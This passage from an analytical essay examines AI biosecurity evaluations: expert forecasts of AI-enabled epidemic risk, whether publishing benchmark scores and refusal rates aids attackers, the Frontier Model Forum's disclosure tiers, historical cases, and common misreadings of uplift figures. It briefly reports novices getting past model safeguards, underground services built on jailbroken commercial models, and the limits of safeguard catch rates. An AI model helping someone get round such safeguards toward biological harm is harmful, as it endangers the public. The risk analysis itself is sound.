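The forecasters also answered hypothetical questions about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

A simple formula can explain the difference. Suppose that a share f of the original risk rises and falls in proportion to novices' success, and the rest doesn't change. If novices become k times as likely to succeed, their part of the risk grows from f to fk, and the other part stays at 1 − f. The total is therefore multiplied by:

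1 − f + fk = 1 + f(k − 1)

In the forecasters' answers, k is 5 and the risk is multiplied by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Then 1 + 4f = 2.33, so f is about one third. When they assumed that half the novices would succeed, so that k is 10, the median risk was 1.3%. This is about 4.33 times the original risk, which gives a similar f of about 0.37.

The agreement is encouraging, but neither value is precise. The published medians are rounded, so the true figures could be 0.25% to 0.35% and 0.65% to 0.75%, which would put f anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.5. A median also combines the answers of people who disagree, so it's possible that no individual forecaster reasoned this way. The next table shows how much the assumption matters, using both the hypothetical figures and two from the laboratory trial's pooled analysis.

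| Novice success multiplied by | Total risk if f = 1/5 | Total risk if f = 1/3 | Total risk if f = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (best estimate for a typical task) | × 1.08 | × 1.14 | × 1.21 |
| 2.62 (upper end of that estimate's range) | × 1.32 | × 1.54 | × 1.81 |
| 5 (hypothetical) | × 1.8 | × 2.3 | × 3.0 |
| 10 (hypothetical) | × 2.8 | × 4.0 | × 5.5 |

If f is one third, novices doing "1.4 times as well" would raise the total risk by about 14%, for example from 0.3% to 0.34%. This assumes that an attacker's chance of success rises by the same factor as success on a single laboratory task.

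The share f also changes as models improve. After a fivefold uplift, novices would account for five sevenths of the total risk instead of one third. Further uplift would then raise the total almost in proportion, so a small f would be reassuring only at first.

The forecasters expected slow progress. After seeing the results, the median respondent predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If f is one third, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 11% would increase the total risk by about 40%. But forecasters had already been wrong about this trial once, and experts had badly misjudged how soon models would match the virologists.

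### Do high scores justify precaution?

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the trials published by late 2024, before o3's VCT result and the Active Site trial, and concluded that the language models of that time did not pose an immediate risk. After one early exercise, researchers warned that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but the exercise had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. A team at RAND made that comparison with 45 participants and found that those with models did not produce significantly better plans. Peppin and colleagues also found no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack.

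*How to solve AI biosecurity*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents that conclusion as an example of how quickly things have changed. It notes that by April 2025 OpenAI saw its own models as approaching its "High" level. This is evidence that a well-informed company had changed its mind, but the level was also OpenAI's own judgement. A better reason to discount the earlier conclusion is that it relied on small trials of much weaker models, and such trials can easily miss a real effect.

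The objection about the later stages has held up better. The Active Site trial has since tested some practical steps, and its main result showed no sign that models helped beginners complete them. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain and policymakers to focus more on AI tools built for biology. If they are right, publicity about chatbots' test scores could draw attention away from more relevant systems.

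Ho and Berg share many of these doubts, although they wrote after the VCT results. They consider the VCT more informative than the other common biology benchmarks because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. But they argue that low benchmark scores are more useful than high ones. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous" because the test leaves out so much of the real task, including access to a suitable laboratory and the physical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work.

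Neither omission proves that the risk is small. Ho and Berg note that virologists don't treat manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to build weapons, but don't provide strong evidence that they can. On that basis, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

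The case for precaution thus doesn't depend on a high score proving danger. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team acknowledged great uncertainty about what models can do and said each evaluation aims to measure one specific capability. He still warned that, without safeguards, models could make rare expertise commonplace. Even a small probability of harm can justify some expense if the harm is large enough. The experts' conditional forecast implied at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Someone who gave that forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise expected no increase, would still expect at least 120 additional deaths a year.

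Critics can fairly reply that any guessed probability looks important when multiplied by 100,000 deaths, and that the same method would justify precautions against many other speculative dangers. The case for precautions is stronger for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as screening DNA orders, than for burdensome restrictions on research. It also depends on whether models raise the probability at all, which the critics say the scores can't establish.

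Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months, to get better evidence. They warn that even these could overstate or understate the danger. A trial that supplies the laboratory and materials may overstate it by removing an obstacle that a real attacker would face. A trial that lasts a few weeks may understate what a highly motivated person could do with much more time.

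## Do the numbers give away hazardous information?

A performance number that gives the public only a rough idea of the danger might still help someone who intends harm. It is far too short to contain a method, but that person might decide to try AI because of it or use it to choose a model.

### How much fits into a score

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A VCT score can be any whole number from 0 to 322, so it has 323 possible values and holds at most log₂ 323, or about 8.3 bits. That is less information than two random letters of the alphabet contain, at 4.7 bits each. It is enough to specify four letters of a genetic sequence, at two bits each, but a virus's genome typically has thousands.

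Publishing more scores doesn't change this much. Reflection AI's scores for 13 open models on 107 questions contain at most about 88 bits in total, equivalent to 19 random letters, which is far too little to describe a laboratory procedure. The text accompanying a score can contain much more information. A few paragraphs about the test questions could reveal details of a method, so testers need to check the description more carefully than the score.

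But even a few performance numbers can be useful to a hostile reader. He can learn from them whether AI helps with his kind of problem, which model helps most, and with which tasks. He can also see how fast models are improving, and may decide to wait for a better one. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), models went from beating the median virologist to beating every virologist in about two years.

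How much a reader learns from a score depends on what they already believed. Information theory measures the surprise in a piece of news, in bits, as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the person had given it. News that a chatbot has matched virologists carries 6.6 bits for someone who had put the chance at 1%, but only 0.15 bits for someone who had put it at 90%. Readers therefore learn much more about whether AI can help from the first high score on a test than from the tenth, although the tenth may still show which model is currently best.

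### An invented attacker with four models

Suppose a man has three hard problems to solve and four models to choose from. Model A solves such problems 50% of the time, B 25%, C 15% and D 10%. He can't tell good advice from bad, so he picks one model and follows its advice on all three, and his project works only if all three answers are right. With model A his chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If he picks at random, his chance is the average for the four models, 3.6%. Telling him which of the four is best takes two bits of information and makes him about three and a half times as likely to succeed.

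The ranking helps him less if he could have guessed it. Suppose he would have chosen the most heavily advertised model, which is the best one 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other three. His chance without the ranking is then already 9%, and the ranking raises it only to 12.5%.

A reader who knows the subject also gains less from a published ranking, because he could put some questions to each model and mark the answers himself. A novice can't mark them, so the ranking is worth most to him, but the Active Site trial suggested that he would also struggle most to carry out the models' advice.

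All of this assumes he would have tried anyway. If he tries only because of the number, publishing it adds an attempt, which could raise expected harm more than any improvement in his choice of model would.

### What finer detail adds

An overall score reveals less than a breakdown. Zhang and colleagues name the main models their novices could use, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and give separate results for each test. From the overall odds ratio of 4.16, readers learn that models help beginners with written biology problems. From the breakdown, they also learn that the models helped a great deal with questions about human pathogens, but not with the long planning exercise. Developers can use this detail to decide which answers need safeguards, but it could also help an attacker work out where he still needs an expert.

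The same study reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Developers need to know this, but a hostile reader also learns from it that a model's refusals may not stop him, which could encourage him more than a test score would.

Refusal rates pose the same problem, though honest readers need them to interpret a low score. A table of scores and refusal rates shows which models are both able and willing to answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that reports not draw undue attention to models that readily produce harmful information and lack adequate safeguards.

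| Published item | What honest readers gain | What hostile readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, model not named | Evidence that the capability exists | A reason to try AI |
| Score for each named model | Knowledge of which developers need to act | A choice of tool |
| Score for each kind of task | Knowledge of which stage needs protection | Knowledge of where they still need a specialist |
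| Scores over time | Time to prepare | A reason to wait for a better model |
| Refusal rate | Evidence of whether safeguards work | Knowledge of which model will answer |
| Sample question | A way to judge what the test measures | An idea of what to ask, and method detail if the testers are careless |

Of these items, only the sample question could easily contain details of methods. The Forum recommends publishing one question from each benchmark with hazardous information, such as the name of the virus, removed. Readers can then see whether the test measures knowledge of textbook facts or judgement that comes from laboratory work.

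### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers. Under its precautionary approach, developers share information more widely only when highly confident that this won't create information or attention hazards. It also marks the items whose tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Normally in this tier | In this tier, depending on the results |
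|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' background, methods and results of public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, key findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, techniques for improving the model's performance |
| 3. Private | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

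Trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. Private information goes only to those who can act on it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. Information about a weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Most performance numbers belong in the public tier. The Forum wants reports to give models' accuracy, the human baseline and a general risk level, both before and after safeguards. It wants results on public benchmarks published whatever the testers found, but whether to publish "key findings", which include results from private datasets, depends on what they found. Some datasets are private because their questions contain hazardous knowledge. A developer following this advice would have to publish a high score on a public test, but could withhold a high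 score on a private test that came closer to the real danger.

### Less detail about more dangerous models

The Forum says that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private if they find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level. Readers would then get a category label instead of a number just as the danger became serious.

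The more a model can do, the more a hostile reader gains from learning its name and strengths. In the invented example, the ranking was valuable because model A was much better than the others. If all four models had been useless, publishing their scores would have revealed nothing hazardous.

The public would get a distorted record, however. Someone who plotted the published scores would see them rise to just below the threshold and then stop, and might conclude that progress had stalled. Policymakers would be unable to compare models when they most needed to. Withholding the scores also wouldn't hide much from an attacker who knew the policy, since a missing score would suggest that the model had crossed the threshold.

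Withholding results can also protect a company instead of the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which compares ways of reporting on outside assessments, notes that publishing nothing protects sensitive information but also limits the developer's reputational and legal risks. Outsiders can't tell which of these is the reason. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks testers to explain what prevented them from publishing and how they deal with the risk that some evaluations are never published. Readers could then at least tell a withheld score from a test that nobody ran.

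Organizations have sometimes published results even when a model scored high. SecureBio published GPT-5.5's result after the model had beaten every virologist, and Anthropic published the number of critical failures in its trials of Mythos Preview.

The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, there is less harmful information to protect. Outsiders also need the details to check the claim, because a developer that is mistaken might release a dangerous model without safeguards.

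Testers can also easily get a reassuring result by accident. The model may refuse to answer, the testers may not try hard enough to get good answers, or the trial may be too small. To believe that a model can't do something, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. But the experts consulted by the Forum could not agree to make this information public, because it may also show attackers how to get more out of a model. As a compromise, the brief suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach and keeping the technique itself within trusted networks.

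### The al-Qaeda email

The fear that warnings attract attackers has some historical support. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, emailed Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the email in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Their source is an account by Alan Cullison of *The Wall Street Journal*, who found documents about the group's weapons programme on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

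By his account, repeated public concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials drew al-Qaeda's attention to them. Uplift figures similarly indicate how easy a task is, so the email may be more relevant to them than to a label such as "biological risk".

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in mind. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. His statement, much like a performance number, gave a memorable quantity without a method.

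The email doesn't prove that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and the organisation's structure, formalised in the early 1990s, already included a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) attributes the weapons programme to this longstanding ambition. At most, the warnings steered an existing ambition towards a particular kind of weapon, which is still what Bostrom means by an attention hazard.

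The programme began the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and failed. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The group had to abandon his successor's laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in October 2001. If the warnings did lead to an extra attempt, they didn't supply the skills or materials to make it work.

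Al-Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. A group with the same plan today might take "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" to mean that it no longer needs to recruit a specialist. That would be a misreading, but it could still prompt an attempt.

### What the atomic bomb gave away

In the chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one secret about the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it could be built. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Because many countries had able scientists and good laboratories, he expected others to build one within a few years.

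The 50% is a figure of speech, but historians describe the episode in similar terms. Steven Shapin writes that the biggest secret was out once the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. No publication policy could have protected it after that. Alex Wellerstein recounts how scientists had argued since 1945 that there was no single "atomic secret", because researchers in any nation with the resources could discover the relevant facts of nature.

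Hiroshima showed that the whole bomb project worked, whereas o3's score of 43.8% showed only that a model could answer difficult questions about failed experiments. The closest equivalent to Hiroshima would be a trial in which beginners using a model completed every stage of a dangerous project. In the Active Site trial, hardly any beginners finished even the harmless core tasks. By Wiener's reasoning, publishing that result might discourage attackers, since it suggests that the problem is still hard.

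Wiener was arguing against secrecy. He described an equation that came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Because secrecy kept the groups apart, each had to solve it independently, which he thought had delayed the work by six months to a year or more. He believed that, in normal circumstances, making sure one's own side had knowledge was both harder and more important than keeping it from an enemy. AI developers could lose time in the same way if each had to discover a danger that another had already found, and this is a good reason to have a tier for trusted networks.

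### Forty thousand toxic molecules

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published a performance figure but withheld the details behind it. Two of them worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software designs possible drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team set the software to seek toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

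The number of molecules depends on where the team set its threshold and how long the computer ran. It works out to about 110 a minute. The toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, says his team didn't make or test any of the molecules, or check whether the new ones could be made. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software, but not how toxic the resulting molecules were.

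An attacker could do almost nothing with the figure of 40,000. The fact that ordinary drug-design software could be used for this purpose was more useful, and the paper would have revealed that even without the number.

The team was also careful with the paper's other details. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut details the authors had left in. The reviewers could see the withheld information, so someone other than the authors had checked it.

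Officials responded quickly. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ekins also lists a call from the FBI and a talk to the Australia Group, a group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. Other people emailed to ask for the molecules. Ekins writes that the team would never share them, but he doesn't say who asked or why, and they may have been curious chemists. Still, the requests show that publishing a number can make people want the details behind it, so those details have to stay private after publication.

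Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that new rules in response to the number could be premature. She said past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. By the time of his talk, Ekins himself was asking about the publication, "should it have even happened?"

### Would attackers find out anyway?

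People who favour publication reply that attackers hear about capable models from the companies that sell them. The limited evidence from cybercrime supports this. Transmit Security cites a finding by CrowdStrike, another security company, that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Transmit Security adds that convenience often matters more to criminals than benchmark performance. ReliaQuest, a third security company, reports that attackers weigh capability, reliability, cost and control, and increasingly prefer open models without restrictions. All three companies sell protection against such attackers, so their accounts deserve some caution. If attackers do weigh capability, a published score could affect their choice, but it would be one consideration among several.

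Hostile users can also try the models themselves. Google describes underground services, such as Xanthorox, that claim to have their own AI but secretly rely on jailbroken commercial models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. It found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that those who benefited were largely skilled already. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge itself. A benchmark score seems unlikely to matter much to people who learn this way.

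This reply is weaker for biology. A hacker can often tell within minutes whether code works, but someone growing cells may need days or weeks to learn that a model's advice was wrong. Testing a company's model also risks detection, since Google, for example, disables accounts it links to malicious activity. Reading a published score is free and leaves no trace with the developer. Scores for open models may deserve the most care, because people can run those models on their own computers without a company monitoring them. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so governments also have a strong interest in knowing how capable it is.

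The strongest case for publication is that defenders need the figures more than attackers do. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, argues that manipulators can already buy or observe the techniques, while defenders need measurements to decide what to detect and fix first. The researchers published their results but withheld the templates that would have made manipulation easier. In biology, this argument depends on whether attackers can get the practical knowledge elsewhere, and al-Qaeda's failure to recruit a suitable specialist suggests that this isn't always easy.

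No public evidence shows that a published AI score has changed what a hostile actor did. The closest cases are the emails to Ekins, whose senders may have been harmless, and al-Zawahiri's message, which is about 25 years older than these scores.

This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such an effect would be hard to detect. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources available to defenders, calls the current view of how attackers use AI "remarkably murky". Al-Zawahiri's reasoning became public only because a reporter happened to buy a computer that contained a record of it.

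Researchers could look for the effect in cybercrime by counting how often forum users mention a model before and after someone publishes a high score for it. The best cases would be scores that outside testers publish weeks after a model's release, when the developer's advertising has died down. Biology would be much harder to study this way, since people planning a biological attack have little reason to discuss their choice of model on a forum.

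## How are the numbers misread, and how often?

Most people see a performance number second-hand, in a headline, a summary or somebody else's review. By then, someone may have left out a test condition or described a score on a written test as an ability to do laboratory work. Journalists make some of these changes, but others begin in the researchers' own abstracts. The changes can make a model look more or less dangerous than the evidence shows, and one writer can make both kinds in the same paragraph.

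### A forecast loses its condition

In mid-2025 TIME magazine ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The story opened by suggesting that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". It was based on the survey in which the median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the estimate was 1.5% "conditional on AI matching" the best team of virologists on the VCT.

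The headline had some basis, because models had met that condition. The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and had to suppose that a model reached this level in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The researchers thought models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. TIME explained the VCT condition in the body of the story, gave both percentages and warned that the forecasters had misjudged the pace of AI progress.

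The experts had said what would follow if a model passed the test. SecureBio found that one had, and TIME's headline combined the two into a prediction the experts hadn't made. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask the same experts again, which it expected to take months, and until then nobody knew whether they would stand by 1.5%. TIME nevertheless described 0.3% as what they believed "before they knew today's AI could help create a bioweapon", as if they had already changed their minds.

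The survey doesn't support the words "than they were just a year ago" either. The experts compared two scenarios for 2028, and the published question didn't ask about 2024. Their forecasts were also for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which could happen within one country, whereas "pandemic" suggests worldwide spread.

Nor is 0.3% the risk in a world without such models. When the experts gave that figure, they had to allow for the possibility that a model would pass the test in time. If C is that event and E is the epidemic, then:

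P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E given C) is 1.5%, P(C) can't be more than 0.2, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. A consistent expert who gave both answers must have thought the condition had at most a one-in-five chance of coming true by early 2026, which fits with most of the experts expecting it after 2030. If the expert gave it a one-in-ten chance, the risk without the capability is about 0.17%, and the capability multiplies it by nine. The published figures are medians, which needn't obey the formula exactly, but "five times" probably understates the difference the experts saw between models that can pass the test and models that can't.

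TIME also reported that safeguards could bring the risk back down to 0.4%. That figure belongs to a different scenario from the 1.5%, one in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus and the risk was 1.25% before safeguards. Readers would naturally subtract the 0.4% from 1.5%, although the reduction was from 1.25%. The reporter is hardly at fault, because the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% without mentioning influenza.

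The wording kept changing as the story spread. Online, TIME had cited "a study of top experts' predictions". In print, TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) cited "a study of top experts", and without the word "predictions" the claim sounds like the experts' measurement. Briefly's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*, a digest of the story, replaced the condition with three vague words: "With AI's role, that risk could surge to 1.5% in any given year." TIME had quoted Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, as saying the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people", but Briefly wrote that AI's capabilities "now dissolve that barrier".

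A similar error can make the world look safer. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that because of the VCT paper "xAI has added new safeguards to their systems". But Andrew Chow, discussing xAI's framework in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reported that xAI had acknowledged the paper and indicated that it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards in future versions of its model. Unless xAI had acted in the meantime, the newsletter presented an intention as something the company had already done.

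### Ratios without rates

A reader who sees only "5 times more likely" can't tell whether the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% or from 10% to 50%. TIME gave the rates a few paragraphs later, but many people read only the headline.

Specialists also give ratios without the underlying rates when they are short of space. In their opening summary, Parry and colleagues wrote that a future trial with "a 5x LLM uplift" would correspond to "a 2x increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak". The underlying rates appear much later: novices' success rises from 5% to 25%, and yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. In his abstract, Justen reported a rise of "more than 4-fold" in the best score on the text-only VCT questions, without the scores themselves. A fourfold rise could be from 2% to 8% or from 10% to 40%.

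A ratio reported alone tends to alarm readers when the outcome is rare and reassure them when it is common. The cell-culture result in the Active Site trial had a risk ratio of 1.25, which sounds small, but about 14 more beginners in every hundred succeeded with a model. Absolute differences can also mislead, since an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk may seem trivial to readers who forget that the risk is of 100,000 deaths.

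Absolute figures are a better starting point than ratios for estimating danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which proposes a way to turn test results into risk estimates, gives the example of a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Among a million such students, 100,000 more would have the ability. That number is the same whether the share rises from 1% to 11%, a ratio of 11, or from 40% to 50%, a ratio of only 1.25.

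### "4.16× more accurate"

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate than controls", but stated only in their results section that 4.16 is an odds ratio. A reader who saw only the abstract and knew that novices without models were right about 5% of the time would expect 21% accuracy with a model, when the actual figure was just over 17%.

That is an exaggeration of about a sixth or slightly more, and it is this small only because success was rare. The error would be much larger if somebody applied "4.16 times" to a task that beginners often manage unaided, because odds ratios and risk ratios differ more when success is common. A mid-2026 review of uplift research has already repeated "4.16 times more accurate than controls" without mentioning odds or the two accuracy rates, so its readers would have to check the paper's results section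 to discover the problem.

Another figure in the same abstract has a different meaning in the results. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrote that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the results, they wrote that 89.6% of those with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The researchers used AI annotators and other automated methods to analyse what participants wrote, which was mostly free text. A person who met a refusal, switched to another model and never mentioned it could therefore count among the 89.6%.

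The participants' high scores suggest that refusals weren't a serious obstacle. But silence about a problem is weaker evidence than a report that there was none, and Zhang and colleagues relied on that silence to draw the strong conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

### "Not significant" becomes "not dangerous"

The mid-2026 review was too reassuring about laboratory work. It cited two trials, the Active Site trial with 153 people and an earlier one with ten. Neither had found a significant overall benefit from models, and the review concluded from them that "any existing novice uplift is not large enough to be dangerous".

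The trials can't support that conclusion. In the smaller one, if the researchers split the ten people evenly, even four successes out of five with a model against one out of five without would not have been statistically significant. The larger trial could not rule out that models more than doubled a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks. The reviewer acknowledged in the next paragraph that both trials were too small and might understate the uplift.

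The review also states that "no group was able to complete all the core tasks" in the Active Site trial. Nine people did complete them, four with models and five without. The reviewer may have meant that neither group succeeded as a whole, but most readers would think nobody finished. This matters for a threat model because readers who think nobody out of 153 succeeded might conclude that the practical work is an almost complete barrier for beginners. Nine successes are about 6%, so we would expect around 60 of a thousand similar beginners to finish the same harmless tasks under the same conditions.

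In the same passage where it understates one result of the trial, the review overstates another. It says that models significantly improved performance on cell culture, but this holds only for the people who attended nearly all their sessions, not for everyone the researchers had assigned to a group.

An older experiment can be misread in the same way. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile groups and plan a biological attack under realistic constraints. It gave randomly chosen teams a language model as well as the internet, and experts scored each plan. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to the scores. Because the experiment compared plans, the number of plans matters more than the number of people. *Bioweapons*, an online research report, counts 12 teams, each of which spent 80 hours on the task. With so few plans, only a very large improvement would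 have reached significance. The models tested are also now far out of date.

Even careful forecasters can make a small trial seem more conclusive than it was. Parry and colleagues summarized the Active Site result as "LLMs were less useful than expected". Their median forecasts were that 12% of beginners would succeed without models and 27% with them, a difference of 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the trial's data are compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 6-point gain, so the forecast difference was clearly too high. But the forecasts also imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Far fewer beginners succeeded than expected, but it remains uncertain whether models were any less helpful, in relative terms, than the forecasters had thought.

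### From a written test to the laboratory

Chow's article, a TIME exclusive, was the first press report of the VCT result, and its headline placed the AI "in the Lab". He began by writing that models "outperform PhD-level virologists in problem-solving in wet labs", and later described the test as the first major study of models' ability "to actually conduct virology lab work". The test consisted of written questions, and no model did any lab work. Readers could infer this from an example question that Donoughe gave elsewhere in the article.

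The trade publication eWeek went further, writing that AI had outperformed expert virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks". The Center for AI Safety, which helped make the test, wrote of "practical virology knowledge", which is more accurate, although "practical" could still suggest hands-on skill. The OECD's incident monitor used the broad title "AI Outperforms Virologists", but its AI-written summary correctly described "advanced lab troubleshooting tests".

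The 94% figure needs two qualifications. The test was about troubleshooting, and each expert answered questions in their own specialties. The table compares only the passages in which seven accounts report the VCT result. The accounts are a convenience sample of English-language texts, so they illustrate how the wording varies but can't show how often the result is misread.

| Account | Description of the result | Mentions troubleshooting | Mentions experts' own specialties |
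|---|---|---|---|
| *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* | Beats 94% of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Beats 94% of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Beats 94% of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Chow | 43.8% against 22.1% | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | Beats experts, no figure | Yes | No |
| eWeek, opening | Beats experts, no figure | No | No |
| *Bioweapons* | "94th percentile among expert virologists" | No | No |

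The last account also obscures where the number came from. *Bioweapons* puts o3's rank in a sentence about "internal evaluations" by OpenAI and Anthropic, as if OpenAI had got the result by testing its own model. Readers can't tell from this sentence whether the result came from an independent test or a company's test of its own product, which deserve different amounts of trust.

Researchers sometimes go beyond their evidence in the same way. Zhang and colleagues wrote that people with limited experience can now perform tasks that "once required years of formal training", such as designing experiments and troubleshooting protocols. But the novices in their study had answered questions about such tasks, and the researchers acknowledged later in the discussion that the study was purely digital.

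Participants in the study also misjudged their own ability. Those with models were more confident than those without, and more accurate at any given level of confidence. But even when they said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45%, compared with roughly 35% for people without models. Such overconfidence could encourage a would-be attacker to make an attempt, but it could also cause the attempt to fail.

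Treating a test result as a real-world rate can also reassure people. OpenAI told Chow that in a thousand hours of adversarial testing, its safeguards had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology. If each attempt had a 1.3% chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, which is far from the near-complete protection that the figure seems to suggest. A real attacker might do worse, because OpenAI could close his account after the first few attempts, or better, if he had a trick that the testers hadn't thought of. Readers can't infer how often determined attackers fail from a rate measured against those testers.

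### Alarm and reassurance

The alarming errors are partly the fault of people who want attention, and the reassuring ones are partly the fault of people with something to sell. TIME had exclusives on both the forecasting study and the VCT result, which gave it a reason to emphasize them, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in quoting the best figure for its safeguards.

However, several of the cases don't fit. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave an overly favorable account of what xAI had done. The mid-2026 review, which found laboratory uplift too small to be dangerous, also called for stricter scrutiny of open models and urged regulators to stay vigilant. Zhang and colleagues published the correct interpretation of 4.16 in the same paper as the misleading one.

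Most of these errors seem to come from shortening a text. A writer with room for only one sentence keeps the number and drops its context, and what is dropped determines whether the error exaggerates or understates the danger. The TIME headline left out the condition and the starting rate, which made the finding more alarming. The review's conclusion about laboratory work left out the width of the interval, so a trial that couldn't detect a modest effect appeared to show there was none.

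If that is right, accounts of forecasts and benchmark scores should more often be alarming, and accounts of small trials more often reassuring. The cases here fit this pattern, but they are too few to test it.

### What medicine has counted

The cases above aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often such errors happen. Medical researchers have measured the rates of three closely related errors in large numbers of texts.

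*Ratio Measures in Leading Medical Journals* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2006) examined 222 articles in six major journals. Each article reported a ratio in its abstract and had a study design that allowed the underlying rates to be calculated. In 150 of them (68%), the abstract didn't give the rates behind the first ratio. About half of those 150 gave the rates elsewhere in the article, and the rest didn't give them at all. These journals were among the most carefully edited in medicine, so careless reporters can't be the explanation.

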